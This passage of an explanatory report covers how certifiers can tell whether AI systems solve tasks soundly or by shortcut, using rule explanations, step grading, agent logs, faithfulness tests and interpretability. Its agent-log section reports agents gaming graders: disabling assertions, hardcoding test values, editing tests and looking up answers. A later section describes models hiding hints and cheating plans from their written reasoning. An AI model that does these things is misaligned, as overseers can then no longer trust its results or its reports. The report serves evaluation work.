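| o3's stated rule (text) | Test grids | Right answers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 275 | 264 | 96% |
| Unintended | 137 | 76 | 55% |
| Incorrect | 65 | 23 | 35% |

Unintended rules therefore often failed on the test grid, even though they fitted all the examples. Harder puzzles may have led to more unintended rules, which would explain part of the difference. But o3's answers matched its stated rules about 98 percent of the time, so most of these failures probably came from rules that did not extend to the test grid, which are shortcuts by this report's definition.

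Some of the 76 successes may also have come from shortcuts. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, the solver had to identify the one at the bottom. Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This works on every test grid for that puzzle, because the shapes on top hide parts of the bottom one. It would fail on a similar puzzle with a thin, sprawling shape on top of a solid one. The main practical benefit of asking for the rule is that the certifier can then write such a puzzle, which would not be possible without reading the rule.

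When the puzzles were given as pictures instead of text, scores understated how often the models found the intended rule. o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0 percent of the grids but got only 29.2 percent right. Nearly half the time that it found the intended rule, it still produced a wrong grid, often because it misjudged the grid's size or the position of an object. The other two models showed the same pattern. A developer who saw only the scores might try to improve the model's reasoning when its vision was the bigger problem. The models still could not be certified to solve puzzles from pictures, since users need the right grid.

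The rules also varied from one attempt to the next. When Beger and colleagues gave the models 48 of the test grids three times, the overall share of each kind of rule stayed about the same. But each model's rule was of the same kind all three times for only 54 to 56 percent of the grids. Disagreement between raters may explain some of this variation, though probably not all. So a certifier can estimate how often a model uses each kind of rule, but cannot tell from one explanation how the model solves a particular puzzle.

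These models are now old, and newer ones solve far more puzzles of this type. In a preliminary test of a later model, GPT-5.2, Beger and colleagues replaced the digits with symbols such as "?" and "&". Accuracy on ARC-AGI-1, a harder collection, fell from 77 and 81 percent in two runs to 63 and 67 percent. They take this as a sign that the model had become too dependent on the digits, but it might also have had trouble reading grids of punctuation marks. Keeping the digits but changing which colour each one stands for would distinguish these explanations, because it would remove any pattern in the numbers while keeping the format familiar.

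### Grading the steps in mathematics

Teachers mark written working because a pupil can reach a right answer by a method that will fail on the next problem. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) marked the working of 29 language models on IneqMath, a set of olympiad-level inequality problems. Each problem has a short final answer, such as the largest value an expression can take. AI judges checked that answer and searched the written solution for four kinds of flaw: relying on special cases, skipping logical steps, using unjustified approximations and miscalculating.

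Special cases are tempting. For example, if *a*, *b* and *c* are non-negative numbers that add up to 3, a solver looking for the largest value of an expression in them might just try setting all three to 1.

| Expression | Value when all three are 1 | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| *ab* + *bc* + *ca* | 3 | 3 |
| *a*²*b* + *b*²*c* + *c*²*a* | 3 | 4, when *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0 |

The shortcut gives the right answer to the first problem but the wrong answer to the second. If a test contained only problems like the first, graders could detect the shortcut from the written solutions but not from the final answers.

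Even o1, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, gave a right answer with acceptable steps on fewer than 10 percent of the problems in IneqMath. Requiring acceptable steps as well as a right answer lowered one model's accuracy by 65.5 percentage points.

Human graders found a similar gap in spring 2025. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), experts marked language models' full proofs for the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro received 25 percent of the marks, and every other model in the original comparison received less than 5 percent. Some of these models had done well in competitions that ask only for a final number.

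The best systems quickly closed the gap between finding answers and justifying them. In July 2025, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score, for proofs written in ordinary language. In 2026, AI systems proved new theorems. The poor results of early 2025 are therefore weak evidence about current leading models, but they do show that a model can be far better at finding answers than at justifying them. A certifier should therefore grade the steps of the version under review, especially if it is a smaller or cheaper one.

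Step grading, like a computer check of a formal proof, establishes whether the argument is valid, not how the model found the answer. A model might guess the answer from a special case and then construct a valid proof, as mathematicians often do. A missing step doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut either, since it may have left out an obvious step. The certifier can ask for the missing step or give the model a problem like the second one in the table.

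### Reading the logs of AI agents

An AI *agent* is a system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching the web, editing files and running programs. Its log resembles a student's PISA log but may run to thousands of lines. Because the log records what the agent did, it can show a shortcut that the agent left out of its summary.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, built a tool that uses a language model to search the logs of its agent tests. CAISI found that agents had succeeded on some tasks by cheating. It sorts these cases into *solution contamination*, where the agent gets information that reveals the answer, and *grader gaming*, where the agent exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring to earn credit without doing the intended task.

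| What CAISI found in the logs | Why the success does not carry over to real work |
|---|---|
| Looking up published walkthroughs for hacking exercises | A new system has no walkthrough |
| Finding a newer version of the code the agent was supposed to repair | Nobody has yet repaired the user's code |
| Crashing a server with a generic attack instead of exploiting the intended weakness | Crashing a server does not show that the agent can find weaknesses |
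| Switching off assertions, the lines that stop a program when something is wrong | The fault is still there |
| Adding code that works only for the test | Users will enter other values |

As an example of the last kind of cheating, suppose an agent has to write a program that recognises leap years, and the test checks 1900, 2000 and 2024. A program that returns yes for 2000 and 2024 and no for every other year will pass, but it will be wrong about 2028.

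Other evaluators had already seen similar behaviour. CAISI cites the research organisation METR, which observed models changing the tests or the scoring code, often successfully. It also cites the company Scale AI, which caught models searching the web for answers to the questions they were working on.

Whether looking something up is a shortcut depends on what the certificate covers. Programmers consult published code all the time, and an agent that does so may be using a sound strategy for routine work. The same lookup is a shortcut if the certificate covers problems that nobody has solved yet.

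A certifier should not automatically count a task as failed because the agent looked up the answer, since the agent might have solved it without help. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks, and the logs show that it looked up the answer in 15 of those 60. Its rate of legitimate success could be anywhere from 45 to 60 percent, depending on how many of the 15 it could have solved on its own. The certifier can find out by blocking access to the answers and running those 15 tasks again.

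Evaluators can also use logs to find out why an agent failed. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* urges them to look for problems such as refusals and faults in the tools. If an agent fails because a search tool stopped working, the failure does not show that the agent lacks the skill the task was meant to measure.

Reading a few logs is not enough to rule out rare cheating. If an agent cheats in 1 percent of its runs, a reviewer who reads 50 logs at random has about a 60 percent chance of seeing no cheating. CAISI warns that spot checks may miss rare behaviour and recommends AI tools that can search every log. A certifier that uses such a tool has to check the tool as well.

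In *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment*, Doleh, Somers and Chinnam (2026) had a language model rate other models' responses on nine qualities, with six questions for each quality. In early trials, the ratings for the six questions on handling complexity were almost unrelated to one another, as were those on avoiding fabrication. The judge also gave low marks for tool use in tests where the models had no tools. After several rounds of revision, the six questions for each quality gave reasonably consistent ratings. But consistent ratings can still be wrong, and this judge had access to the responses, not the computation behind them. A certifier can test a log-reading tool more directly by giving it logs with known cases of cheating and counting how many it finds and how many honest runs it flags.

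A clean log does not rule out a shortcut. An agent that memorised the answer during training does not need to look it up, so its log may look exactly like the log of an agent that solved the problem. The certifier needs new tasks to tell the two apart.

### When to believe an explanation

An explanation is *faithful* if it describes the process that actually produced the answer. The ConceptARC study by Beger and colleagues is somewhat encouraging, because the model's answer matched its stated rule more than 90 percent of the time in every setting they checked. A match is the strongest evidence when the answer is wrong, because many rules lead to the right grid but few lead to one particular wrong grid. A rule that predicts the model's exact mistake has therefore probably captured something about how the model reached it. Even so, the model may have found the answer some other way and written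 a rule to fit.

A stricter test changes something that affects the answer and checks whether the explanation mentions it. Researchers at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. When a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the reasoning written before the answer mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent.

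These figures suggest that an explanation that admits to a shortcut is much stronger evidence than one that does not mention it. Suppose the certifier thinks it equally likely that a model used a hint or ignored it. Suppose also that the model mentions a hint 25 percent of the time when it uses one and never otherwise. If the explanation does not mention the hint, the probability that the model used it is

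(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) ≈ 0.43

so the certifier has learned very little. If the explanation does mention it, the certifier can be almost sure. The rates will differ for other models and other kinds of shortcut, so the certifier has to measure them on the system under review.

Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model needs it to reach the answer. An evaluator can check this by having the model answer immediately. If the model fails without the written steps and succeeds with them, writing them out probably helps it reach the answer, though the benefit could come from the extra computation rather than from what the steps say.

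Another way to test whether a model uses its written work is to change a step. When a model solves 4 4/12 − 2 7/12 by converting to improper fractions, it should write 52/12 − 31/12. The certifier can replace the 52 with 53 and let the model continue from there. If the model answers 1 5/6, which is 22/12, it is using the written step. If it still answers 1 3/4 without mentioning the change, it probably got the answer elsewhere. A model that points out the error and corrects it has read the step, but the test doesn't show whether it would otherwise have relied on it.

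Written reasoning becomes weaker evidence of a model's strategy as models become able to do more without writing it down. A model that can solve a problem in its internal computation does not have to write out the decisive step, and the text it produces may be closer to a summary for the reader. Some developers also show users only a shortened version of the reasoning. The certifier then has fewer steps to check, and fewer to change in an experiment.

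Training can also make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. In 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that when they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, it sometimes learned to keep cheating without writing about it. A certifier should ask whether the developer trained the model to make its reasoning look acceptable, and give the reasoning less weight if it did.

People's accounts of themselves have similar limits. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right, and 12 percent chose the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked. People tend to be more reliable when they report the steps of a deliberate calculation as they do it than when they explain why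 they preferred something. This resembles the difference between written reasoning that a model needs to reach its answer and an explanation it adds afterwards.

A teacher who hears a pupil describe borrowing in subtraction can assume that the pupil thinks broadly as the teacher does. A certifier cannot assume this of a language model, which was trained on countless descriptions of borrowing and can produce a good one however it subtracts. Studies of a network's internal computations have found that its explanation of how it adds does not match the method it uses. But a certifier can run experiments on a model that no teacher could run on a pupil, such as asking the same question a thousand times with no memory of earlier attempts, adding a hint to half of them, and changing a single word in the reasoning.

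Erlwanger's interviews were convincing because Benny's rules predicted his answers, including the wrong ones. A certifier can test a model's explanation the same way, by working out what the stated rule would give on new items, especially diagnostic ones, and comparing that with the model's answers. If the explanation describes comparing the two lungs but the answer changes with the hospital's marker, the certifier should rely on the answers rather than the explanation.

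## Checking the strategy inside the network

Erlwanger could question Benny and set him new problems, but he could not alter one step in Benny's reasoning and see whether the answer changed. A certifier who has a neural network's *weights*, the values that training adjusts, can do this with the network. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out a network's procedure from its weights and internal activity.

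To test a hypothesis about how the network reaches its answers, the certifier predicts how changing one internal part will affect them, makes the change and compares the result with the prediction. Suppose the hypothesis is that the chest X-ray reader identifies which hospital an image came from and uses that to decide. The certifier finds a pattern of internal activity that differs between hospitals A and B, and predicts which answers will change when A's images are given B's pattern. If those answers change, the reader uses the hospital. If none do, this pattern doesn't affect them, though the reader may hold the same information elsewhere.

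This test can cover more cues than pasting one hospital's marker onto another's images does. A reader might recognise a hospital from the marker, the border and the scanner's grain together. Changing the internal pattern that combines them tests all three, even if the certifier has listed only the marker.

Finding the pattern would not be enough, because a network can hold information it never uses. Changing the pattern can also mislead, if it puts the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute over experiments that may have activated dormant pathways and so given a false picture of the mechanism. It is therefore safer to copy a pattern the network produces for a real image than to invent one.

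### Addition on a circle

Some of the clearest examples come from small networks trained on modular addition, or clock-face arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible problems.

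The network had learned to add by rotation. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270 degrees and 5 becomes 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network stores each angle as a sine and a cosine, and combines them with a school formula:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

A similar formula gives the sine. Here *w* = 2π*k*/*P*, where *P* is the number of positions on the clock and *k* is how many times the numbers wrap around the circle. The network then gives every possible answer *c* a score:

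score(*c*) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for some or all of the wrong ones. With one circle, some wrong answers score close to 1, so the network adds the scores from several circles with different values of *k*. The table shows the effect for 9 + 5 on a 12-hour clock.

| Possible answer | Score with *k* = 1 | Score with *k* = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
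| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 (right) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The network for 113 numbers used five circles. If this account is right, removing any of the five should make the network less accurate, and removing everything else should not. Nanda and colleagues tested both predictions on the network's output scores. Removing any one circle raised the error considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70 percent. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in one layer with simple formulas, each based on a single circle, and the network's accuracy stayed the same.

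Nanda and colleagues could also measure how far the network relied on memorised answers. It memorised the training problems early on, but needed about 10,000 passes through them before it could solve new ones. Its scores barely moved for most of that time, so they did not show whether anything was changing inside. To find out, Nanda and colleagues removed the five circles and retested the network on the training problems. This disrupts calculated answers but leaves memorised ones mostly intact. The damage grew over the course of training, which showed that the network was gradually switching from memory to calculation. A certifier who suspects that a system has memorised test items could use the same check, but only once someone has worked out the general method.

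### Perfect scores from different algorithms

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition modulo 59. A standard transformer learned the rotation method, which they call the Clock. They also trained a version with its attention held constant. Attention is the mechanism that lets a transformer vary how much each part of the input counts. This version also scored 100 percent, but it used a different method, which they call the Pizza.

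The Pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5, 8 + 6 and 7 + 7 all make 2, and their midpoints all lie on the line between 7 and 1. The line therefore identifies the answer. The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 9 and 3, although the sums are different. The formula for the score shows the same weakness:

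score(*c*) = |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor depends on the distance between the two numbers. It is 1 for 7 + 7, 0.5 for 9 + 5 and 0 for 10 + 4. On a clock with 59 positions, no two positions are exactly opposite, and the network used several circles, each with a small factor for different pairs of numbers. It solved 32.8 percent of the problems with only one circle left and 91.4 percent with three.

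Zhong and colleagues used the formulas to tell the methods apart. When they restricted the constant-attention network to a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75 percent. But many networks fitted neither description. Only 34 percent of the one-layer networks they trained, and 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in circles. Others arranged them along a line or a more complicated curve, and the study did not explain their methods.

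Whether Clock and Pizza count as different strategies depends on the level of detail. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out one abstract algorithm. The difference matters to a certifier if it could affect an answer that the certificate covers. The certifier can test all 59 × 59 = 3,481 problems, and both methods are sound. If the certificate also covered a compressed version of the network with rounded weights, the certifier should look most closely at nearly opposite numbers, where the Pizza method has the least room for error.

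An examiner can also miss a method by describing the network in the wrong terms, as happened with Othello-GPT's record of the board. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use every possible frequency in no simple pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the pattern is simple when each number is written as a power of the same base. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5. The networks multiply by adding exponents, but the earlier analysis used a tool suited to adding the numbers themselves.

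Knowing the method is most useful when there are too many problems to test them all. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a one-layer transformer, studied by Quirke and Barez, that adds five-digit numbers but fails on rare sums such as 77778 + 22222, where a carry from the last digits has to pass through all four other columns. This happens in about 1 in 22,000 sums with random digits, so a test of 1,000 would probably not include one. A certifier who knew how the network handles carries would know to test these sums.

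### How a language model adds

In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller language models at the time, adds two-digit numbers. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes the method they used. It replaces some parts of the network with more readable components trained to imitate them. The researchers then trace a calculation through this *replacement model*. Because the replacement only approximates the original, the result is a hypothesis about the original network that still needs testing.

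When researchers studied how the network adds 36 and 59, they found two parallel paths. One path estimated the size of the answer, combining "near 36" and "near 60" into "near 92". The other worked out the last digit exactly, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, the two paths gave 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They also traced the answer in this conversation and found the same two paths as before. They point out that a model learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to add through a separate process.

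The researchers also tested the last-digit path by changing it. The internal pattern for "6 plus 9" was active in many texts with no written sum. One was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the publication year. The journal began around 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the pattern for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998, as it should if the pattern supplies the last digit.

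This is good evidence for one step in one example. Results for other behaviours of the same model were less clear. To change how the model responded to unfamiliar names, the researchers often had to make internal patterns much stronger than normal, which they took as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

### Whether the two-path method is sound

Suppose the model chooses the number with the right last digit that is nearest to its estimate. Numbers with the same last digit are 10 apart, so the answer is right whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. For 36 + 59, an estimate of 92 is off by 3 and leads to the correct answer, 95, while an estimate of 89 is off by 6 and leads to 85.

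The method is therefore sound for any range of numbers in which the estimate always stays that close. For numbers from 0 to 99, the certifier can check all 10,000 sums directly. For sums in the thousands, the model would need either a much smaller relative error to keep its estimate within 5, or more paths to compute the middle digits. The study covered only two-digit sums, so it doesn't show whether the model has either. For a certificate that covers longer numbers, the method can't be classed as a sound strategy or a shortcut until someone tests it on them. If it fails there, the wrong answers should tend to have the right last digit but be off by a multiple of 10, so the certifier can look for that error.

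The method also causes trouble for a Q-matrix based on how people add.

| Skill | Schoolbook method for 36 + 59 | Two-path method |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing that 6 + 9 ends in 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Carrying | 1 | 0 |
| Adding the tens exactly | 1 | 0 |
| Estimating the sum | 0 | 1 |

A skill model based on the schoolbook column would count every right answer as evidence that the AI model can carry digits. A certificate that relied on this evidence might wrongly cover long sums that require carrying. But the table also has a row that people and the AI model share. The AI model used the same "6 plus 9" pattern in written sums, journal references and tables of astronomical measurements, so the pattern behaves like a skill that several tasks require. Listing skills can still work in a case like this, as long as the list comes partly from studying the network.

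### How models group visual puzzles

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) looked for a network's own grouping of problems in a much less orderly area than arithmetic. They wrote a program that generates puzzles like those in ConceptARC and used it to make 1,600 new tasks, 100 for each of the 16 original concepts. Each task has three worked examples and ten test grids. They reviewed all the tasks by hand and corrected the 6.2 percent that were inconsistent or ambiguous.

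They tested eight reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. The best of these, Qwen3.5-27B, is far smaller than the strongest models of late 2026. It solved 63 percent of the test grids. Each task had ten grids, and the model solved all ten on only 23 percent of the tasks and at least one on 93 percent, so on about 70 percent it solved some grids but not all.

Mondorf and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to apply a rule consistently. The score alone cannot show whether they had the wrong rule or carried out the right one carelessly. A model that found the right rule for 66 percent of the tasks, and then slipped on 10 percent of the grids, would also solve all ten grids on about 23 percent of the tasks:

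0.66 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.23

Another of their experiments does suggest that wrong or partial rules play a part, at least in a different kind of model. They trained a small network from scratch on the three examples for each task, and it solved all ten grids on 2 percent of the tasks. With 24 examples per task, it did so on 58 percent. More examples rule out more of the rules that happen to fit, but they also give the network more practice.

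To see how Qwen3.5-27B grouped the tasks, the researchers recorded its internal activity after it had read the three examples. They measured how often two tasks with the same label were closer together than two with different labels. A result of 50 percent would mean the label made no difference. The table gives results for the layer where grouping by operation was strongest.

| Label | Example | Same label closer |
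|---|---|---|
| Operation | Recolouring, removing or moving an object | 73.4% |
| Designers' concept | "Inside and Outside" | 64.5% |
| Layout of the grid | Markers around a hollow rectangle | 62.5% |
| Rule for selecting objects | Objects inside the rectangle | 57.7% |

Because tasks with the same operation might simply look alike, the researchers also compared only tasks with similar grids. The first figure fell by less than two percentage points, to 71.6 percent. Measured visual features alone gave about 60 percent.

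A certifier who wanted a skill list for this model could therefore start with operations and check whether they predict its errors better than the designers' concepts do. The evidence does not yet justify replacing one list with the other. Half of the 16 concepts are themselves actions, such as copying or counting, so the two sets of labels overlap. People also wrote all four sets, and a grouping that nobody labelled might fit better still. Most importantly, Mondorf and colleagues did not test whether changing the internal activity changes the answers, and they describe the link to behaviour as only correlational. To test this, they propose shifting a task's internal pattern towards another group and seeing whether the model then applies that group's operation.

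### Several explanations for one network

Even a successful experiment may not single out one explanation. An earlier section described tests on which no amount of data could separate two sets of skills. Méloux and colleagues found a similar problem with explanations of networks. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, on XOR, a task where the answer is yes if exactly one of two inputs is yes. Several procedures give the right answer. One checks that at least one input is yes and that they are not both yes. Another checks whether only the left input is yes, then whether only the right one is.

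The network was small enough for the researchers to list the possible explanations almost completely. They found 85 parts of it that could each do the whole task alone, and on average each part could be read as a series of logical steps in about 536 consistent ways. They also started from two candidate procedures and searched the network for places that might carry them out. A match between a procedure and places in the network passed only if every change they made inside the network had the effect the procedure predicted. In total, 159 matches passed, including at least one for each procedure.

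The median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 parts that each reproduced those layers' output.

These counts probably overstate the difficulty for a certifier. XOR has only four inputs, apart from the small random variations the researchers added, so the data rule out very few explanations. Many of the explanations also differ only in where a step takes place, which rarely matters for certification. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not apply to large language models, but reasonably ask anyone who believes the problem disappears at scale to show why.

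A certifier can work with several explanations if all of them support the claim. For the X-ray reader, the certifier would not need to know which of a hundred explanations of the lung analysis is right if the hospital cannot affect the answer in any of them. If it can in some, the certifier has to find and test images on which the explanations predict different answers. Méloux and colleagues also suggest a stricter standard, under which an explanation must include reasons for leaving out parts of the network. That would help because an explanation of the lung analysis could be accurate and still omit a path through which the marker affects the answer.

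### Complete accounts of large models

It is hard to show from a network's internals that a system does not use a certain shortcut, because the shortcut may be in a part that nobody has examined. Ruling it out completely would take a full account of the network. Anthropic's interpretability team pursued such accounts for years. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explained that the team had shifted towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, because of a growing need to catch and explain misbehaviour. The work includes monitors that inspect internal activity and investigations of why a model misbehaved. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

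A certifier therefore cannot count on either team to supply a full account soon.

According to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), the interpretability company Goodfire argues that individual neurons are easier to understand than most people had assumed. In one of Goodfire's experiments, removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in certain layers raised the model's error by only 2.9 percent. This suggests that a short description could cover most of what a network does. But that description could easily leave out a shortcut that affects one answer in 200, which was the limit in the X-ray claim.

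For now, a certifier of a large model can use internal evidence more confidently to confirm a suspected shortcut than to rule out unknown ones. If changing the hospital pattern changes the diagnosis, the claim fails, even if no one understands the rest of the network.

### Proofs built on an explanation

The strongest case for looking inside a network comes from research that turns an explanation of how it works into a mathematical guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, called compact proofs. Researchers use their explanation to write a program that calculates a lower bound on the network's accuracy over a defined set of inputs. A poor explanation gives a weak bound, but the bound is still correct.

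In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The 151 transformers they trained were right 99.9 percent of the time on average. The networks work by giving larger numbers more attention and copying the number that gets the most. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so in the list 3, 17, 40, 42, the 42 gets about 12 times as much attention as the 40.

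There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible lists. Running the network on all of them proves its accuracy exactly but takes a lot of calculation. A shorter proof uses the network's structure. It checks simplified lists that contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other. If the network is right on all the simplified versions of a list, it must also be right on the list itself. Even shorter proofs use the explanation to group similar cases and assume the worst about each group.

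| Proof | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check simplified lists | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Group similar cases as well | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof saves more computation as the list gets longer. With ten numbers instead of four, there would be about 10¹⁸ possible lists, far too many to run, but the second proof would need only about six times as much computation as before.

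Gross and colleagues also found that guarantees were tighter for networks that matched the explanation more closely, even when the proofs were equally long. Such guarantees partly address the problem of competing explanations. A certifier who has a proof that the network is right at least 95 percent of the time doesn't need to know whether other explanations are possible, because the proof, like a computer-checked theorem, is valid however anyone arrived at it.

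The main obstacle is that the explanation leaves out part of the network. A proof has to allow for all the small unexplained effects adding up in the worst direction. If 100 such effects of 0.01 each were independent and random, their total would typically be about 0.1, but the proof has to allow for 1. For this reason, some of the shorter proofs could guarantee only an accuracy of almost zero, although the networks were nearly perfect. Gross and colleagues expect the problem to affect larger networks too, and suggest settling for estimates of the typical case, which would no longer be proofs.

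The networks in this study had about 8,300 weights each and no layers of ordinary neurons. Qwen3.5-27B has about 27 billion, more than three million times as many. *Evaluating Explanations* cites two later uses of the method, by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues. Wu and colleagues' networks were still small, with a single hidden layer, and had learned mathematical operations such as combining two reorderings of five objects.

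A proof also needs an exact definition of the right answer, which exists for "the largest of four numbers" but not for "shows signs of pneumonia." Part of the X-ray claim could still be stated exactly, because "the answer stays the same when the marker changes" can be defined pixel by pixel for a given set of images without defining pneumonia. Proving this for every possible marker would give more assurance than testing any number of examples with pasted markers. But a typical X-ray model has millions of weights, and enough of them would have to be explained first to keep the worst case small.

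## Deciding whether to certify, and for how long

Without a proof, the certifier has to combine several kinds of imperfect evidence, most of which can refute a claim more firmly than they can support it.

| Evidence | What a bad result can rule out | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Score on ordinary items | The claimed accuracy | Any shortcut that works on the test |
| Skill profile | Mastery of a skill the tasks require | Whether the system used that skill |
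| Diagnostic items | That the system avoids a particular shortcut | Shortcuts for which nobody wrote items |
| Explanations and written work | A sound strategy, if the system states a shortcut that predicts its answers | Whether the explanation is faithful |
| Logs of actions | That the system earned its successes legitimately | Memorised answers |
| Experiments inside the network | That the system ignores a particular cue | Parts of the network nobody examined |

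The certifier should not average these results. If the claim is that markers do not affect the answer, and they do, excellent accuracy cannot make up for that.

### When the evidence conflicts

Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, describe a conflict between a score and a test of how classifiers reach their answers. They built a program that redraws a chest X-ray as if the beam had passed through the patient in the opposite direction. They trained ten classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs, each on data in which beam direction predicted the disease more strongly than in the data for the one before. The usual measure of accuracy, AUC, stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten, but the share of answers that changed when the program redrew the image rose from 11 to 47 percent.

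The certifier should trust the result from the redrawn images here, because there is a good explanation for why the score missed the problem. If the test images contain the same link between beam direction and disease, a classifier that uses the shortcut will score well. Redrawing also changed 11 percent of answers from the classifier with no planted link, perhaps because it alters some signs of disease. Whatever the cause, a tool that changes 11 percent of answers in the best case is too crude to check a limit of 1 in 200.

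When results conflict, the certifier should generally look for an explanation of each one and then write a test item for which the explanations predict different answers.

### Two checks with the same flaw

Agreement between two checks is strong evidence only if they would fail for different reasons. Suppose a system with a sound strategy passes a check 90 percent of the time, and a system with a shortcut passes 20 percent of the time. A pass multiplies the odds of a sound strategy by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. Passing a second, independent check with the same pass rates raises the factor to 4.5², or about 20.

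Suppose that 15 of those 20 percentage points come from a flaw in both checks, such as wrong labels on the test images. A reader with the shortcut then passes both checks about 15 percent of the time instead of 4 percent. Two passes multiply the odds by only 0.81/0.153 ≈ 5.3, hardly more than one pass does.

Research on chest drains shows how easily two checks can share a flaw. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, so a network can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an older network with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them. Such comparisons need labels marking which images show a drain. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses labels published by Jiménez-Sánchez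 and colleagues, and *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) trains an automatic drain detector on labels from the same group. If a system passed both checks, errors in those labels could be the reason.

Pedersen and colleagues found errors of this kind in a different collection of X-rays. Three of the five images they examined showed drains but had been automatically labeled as having none. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but the finding is a good reason to check a sample of labels by hand.

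A shared scoring method can have a similar effect. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 language models on 56 benchmarks to see which benchmarks ranked the models alike. In one analysis, a shared score format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they reduced score format to two categories, marked by a language model or not, a shared concept no longer predicted agreement. Two checks that use the same AI judge may therefore agree because of the judge.

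### The cost of a wrong decision

The certifier can make two mistakes, passing a system that relies on a shortcut or refusing a sound one. Suppose a wrong pass costs 20 times as much as a wrong refusal, and let *p* be the probability that the strategy is sound. Certifying has an expected cost of 20(1 − *p*), and refusing has an expected cost of *p*. Certifying is cheaper when

*p* > 20(1 − *p*)

which means *p* > 20/21, or about 0.952. If a wrong pass cost only five times as much, the threshold would be 0.83, and if it cost 100 times as much, 0.99.

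In the earlier example with one suspected shortcut, two diagnostic items raised the probability to 0.99, which is high enough to certify. Allowing for a second shortcut lowered it to 0.55, too low to certify. The reliability of the threshold therefore depends on which possibilities the certifier has considered.

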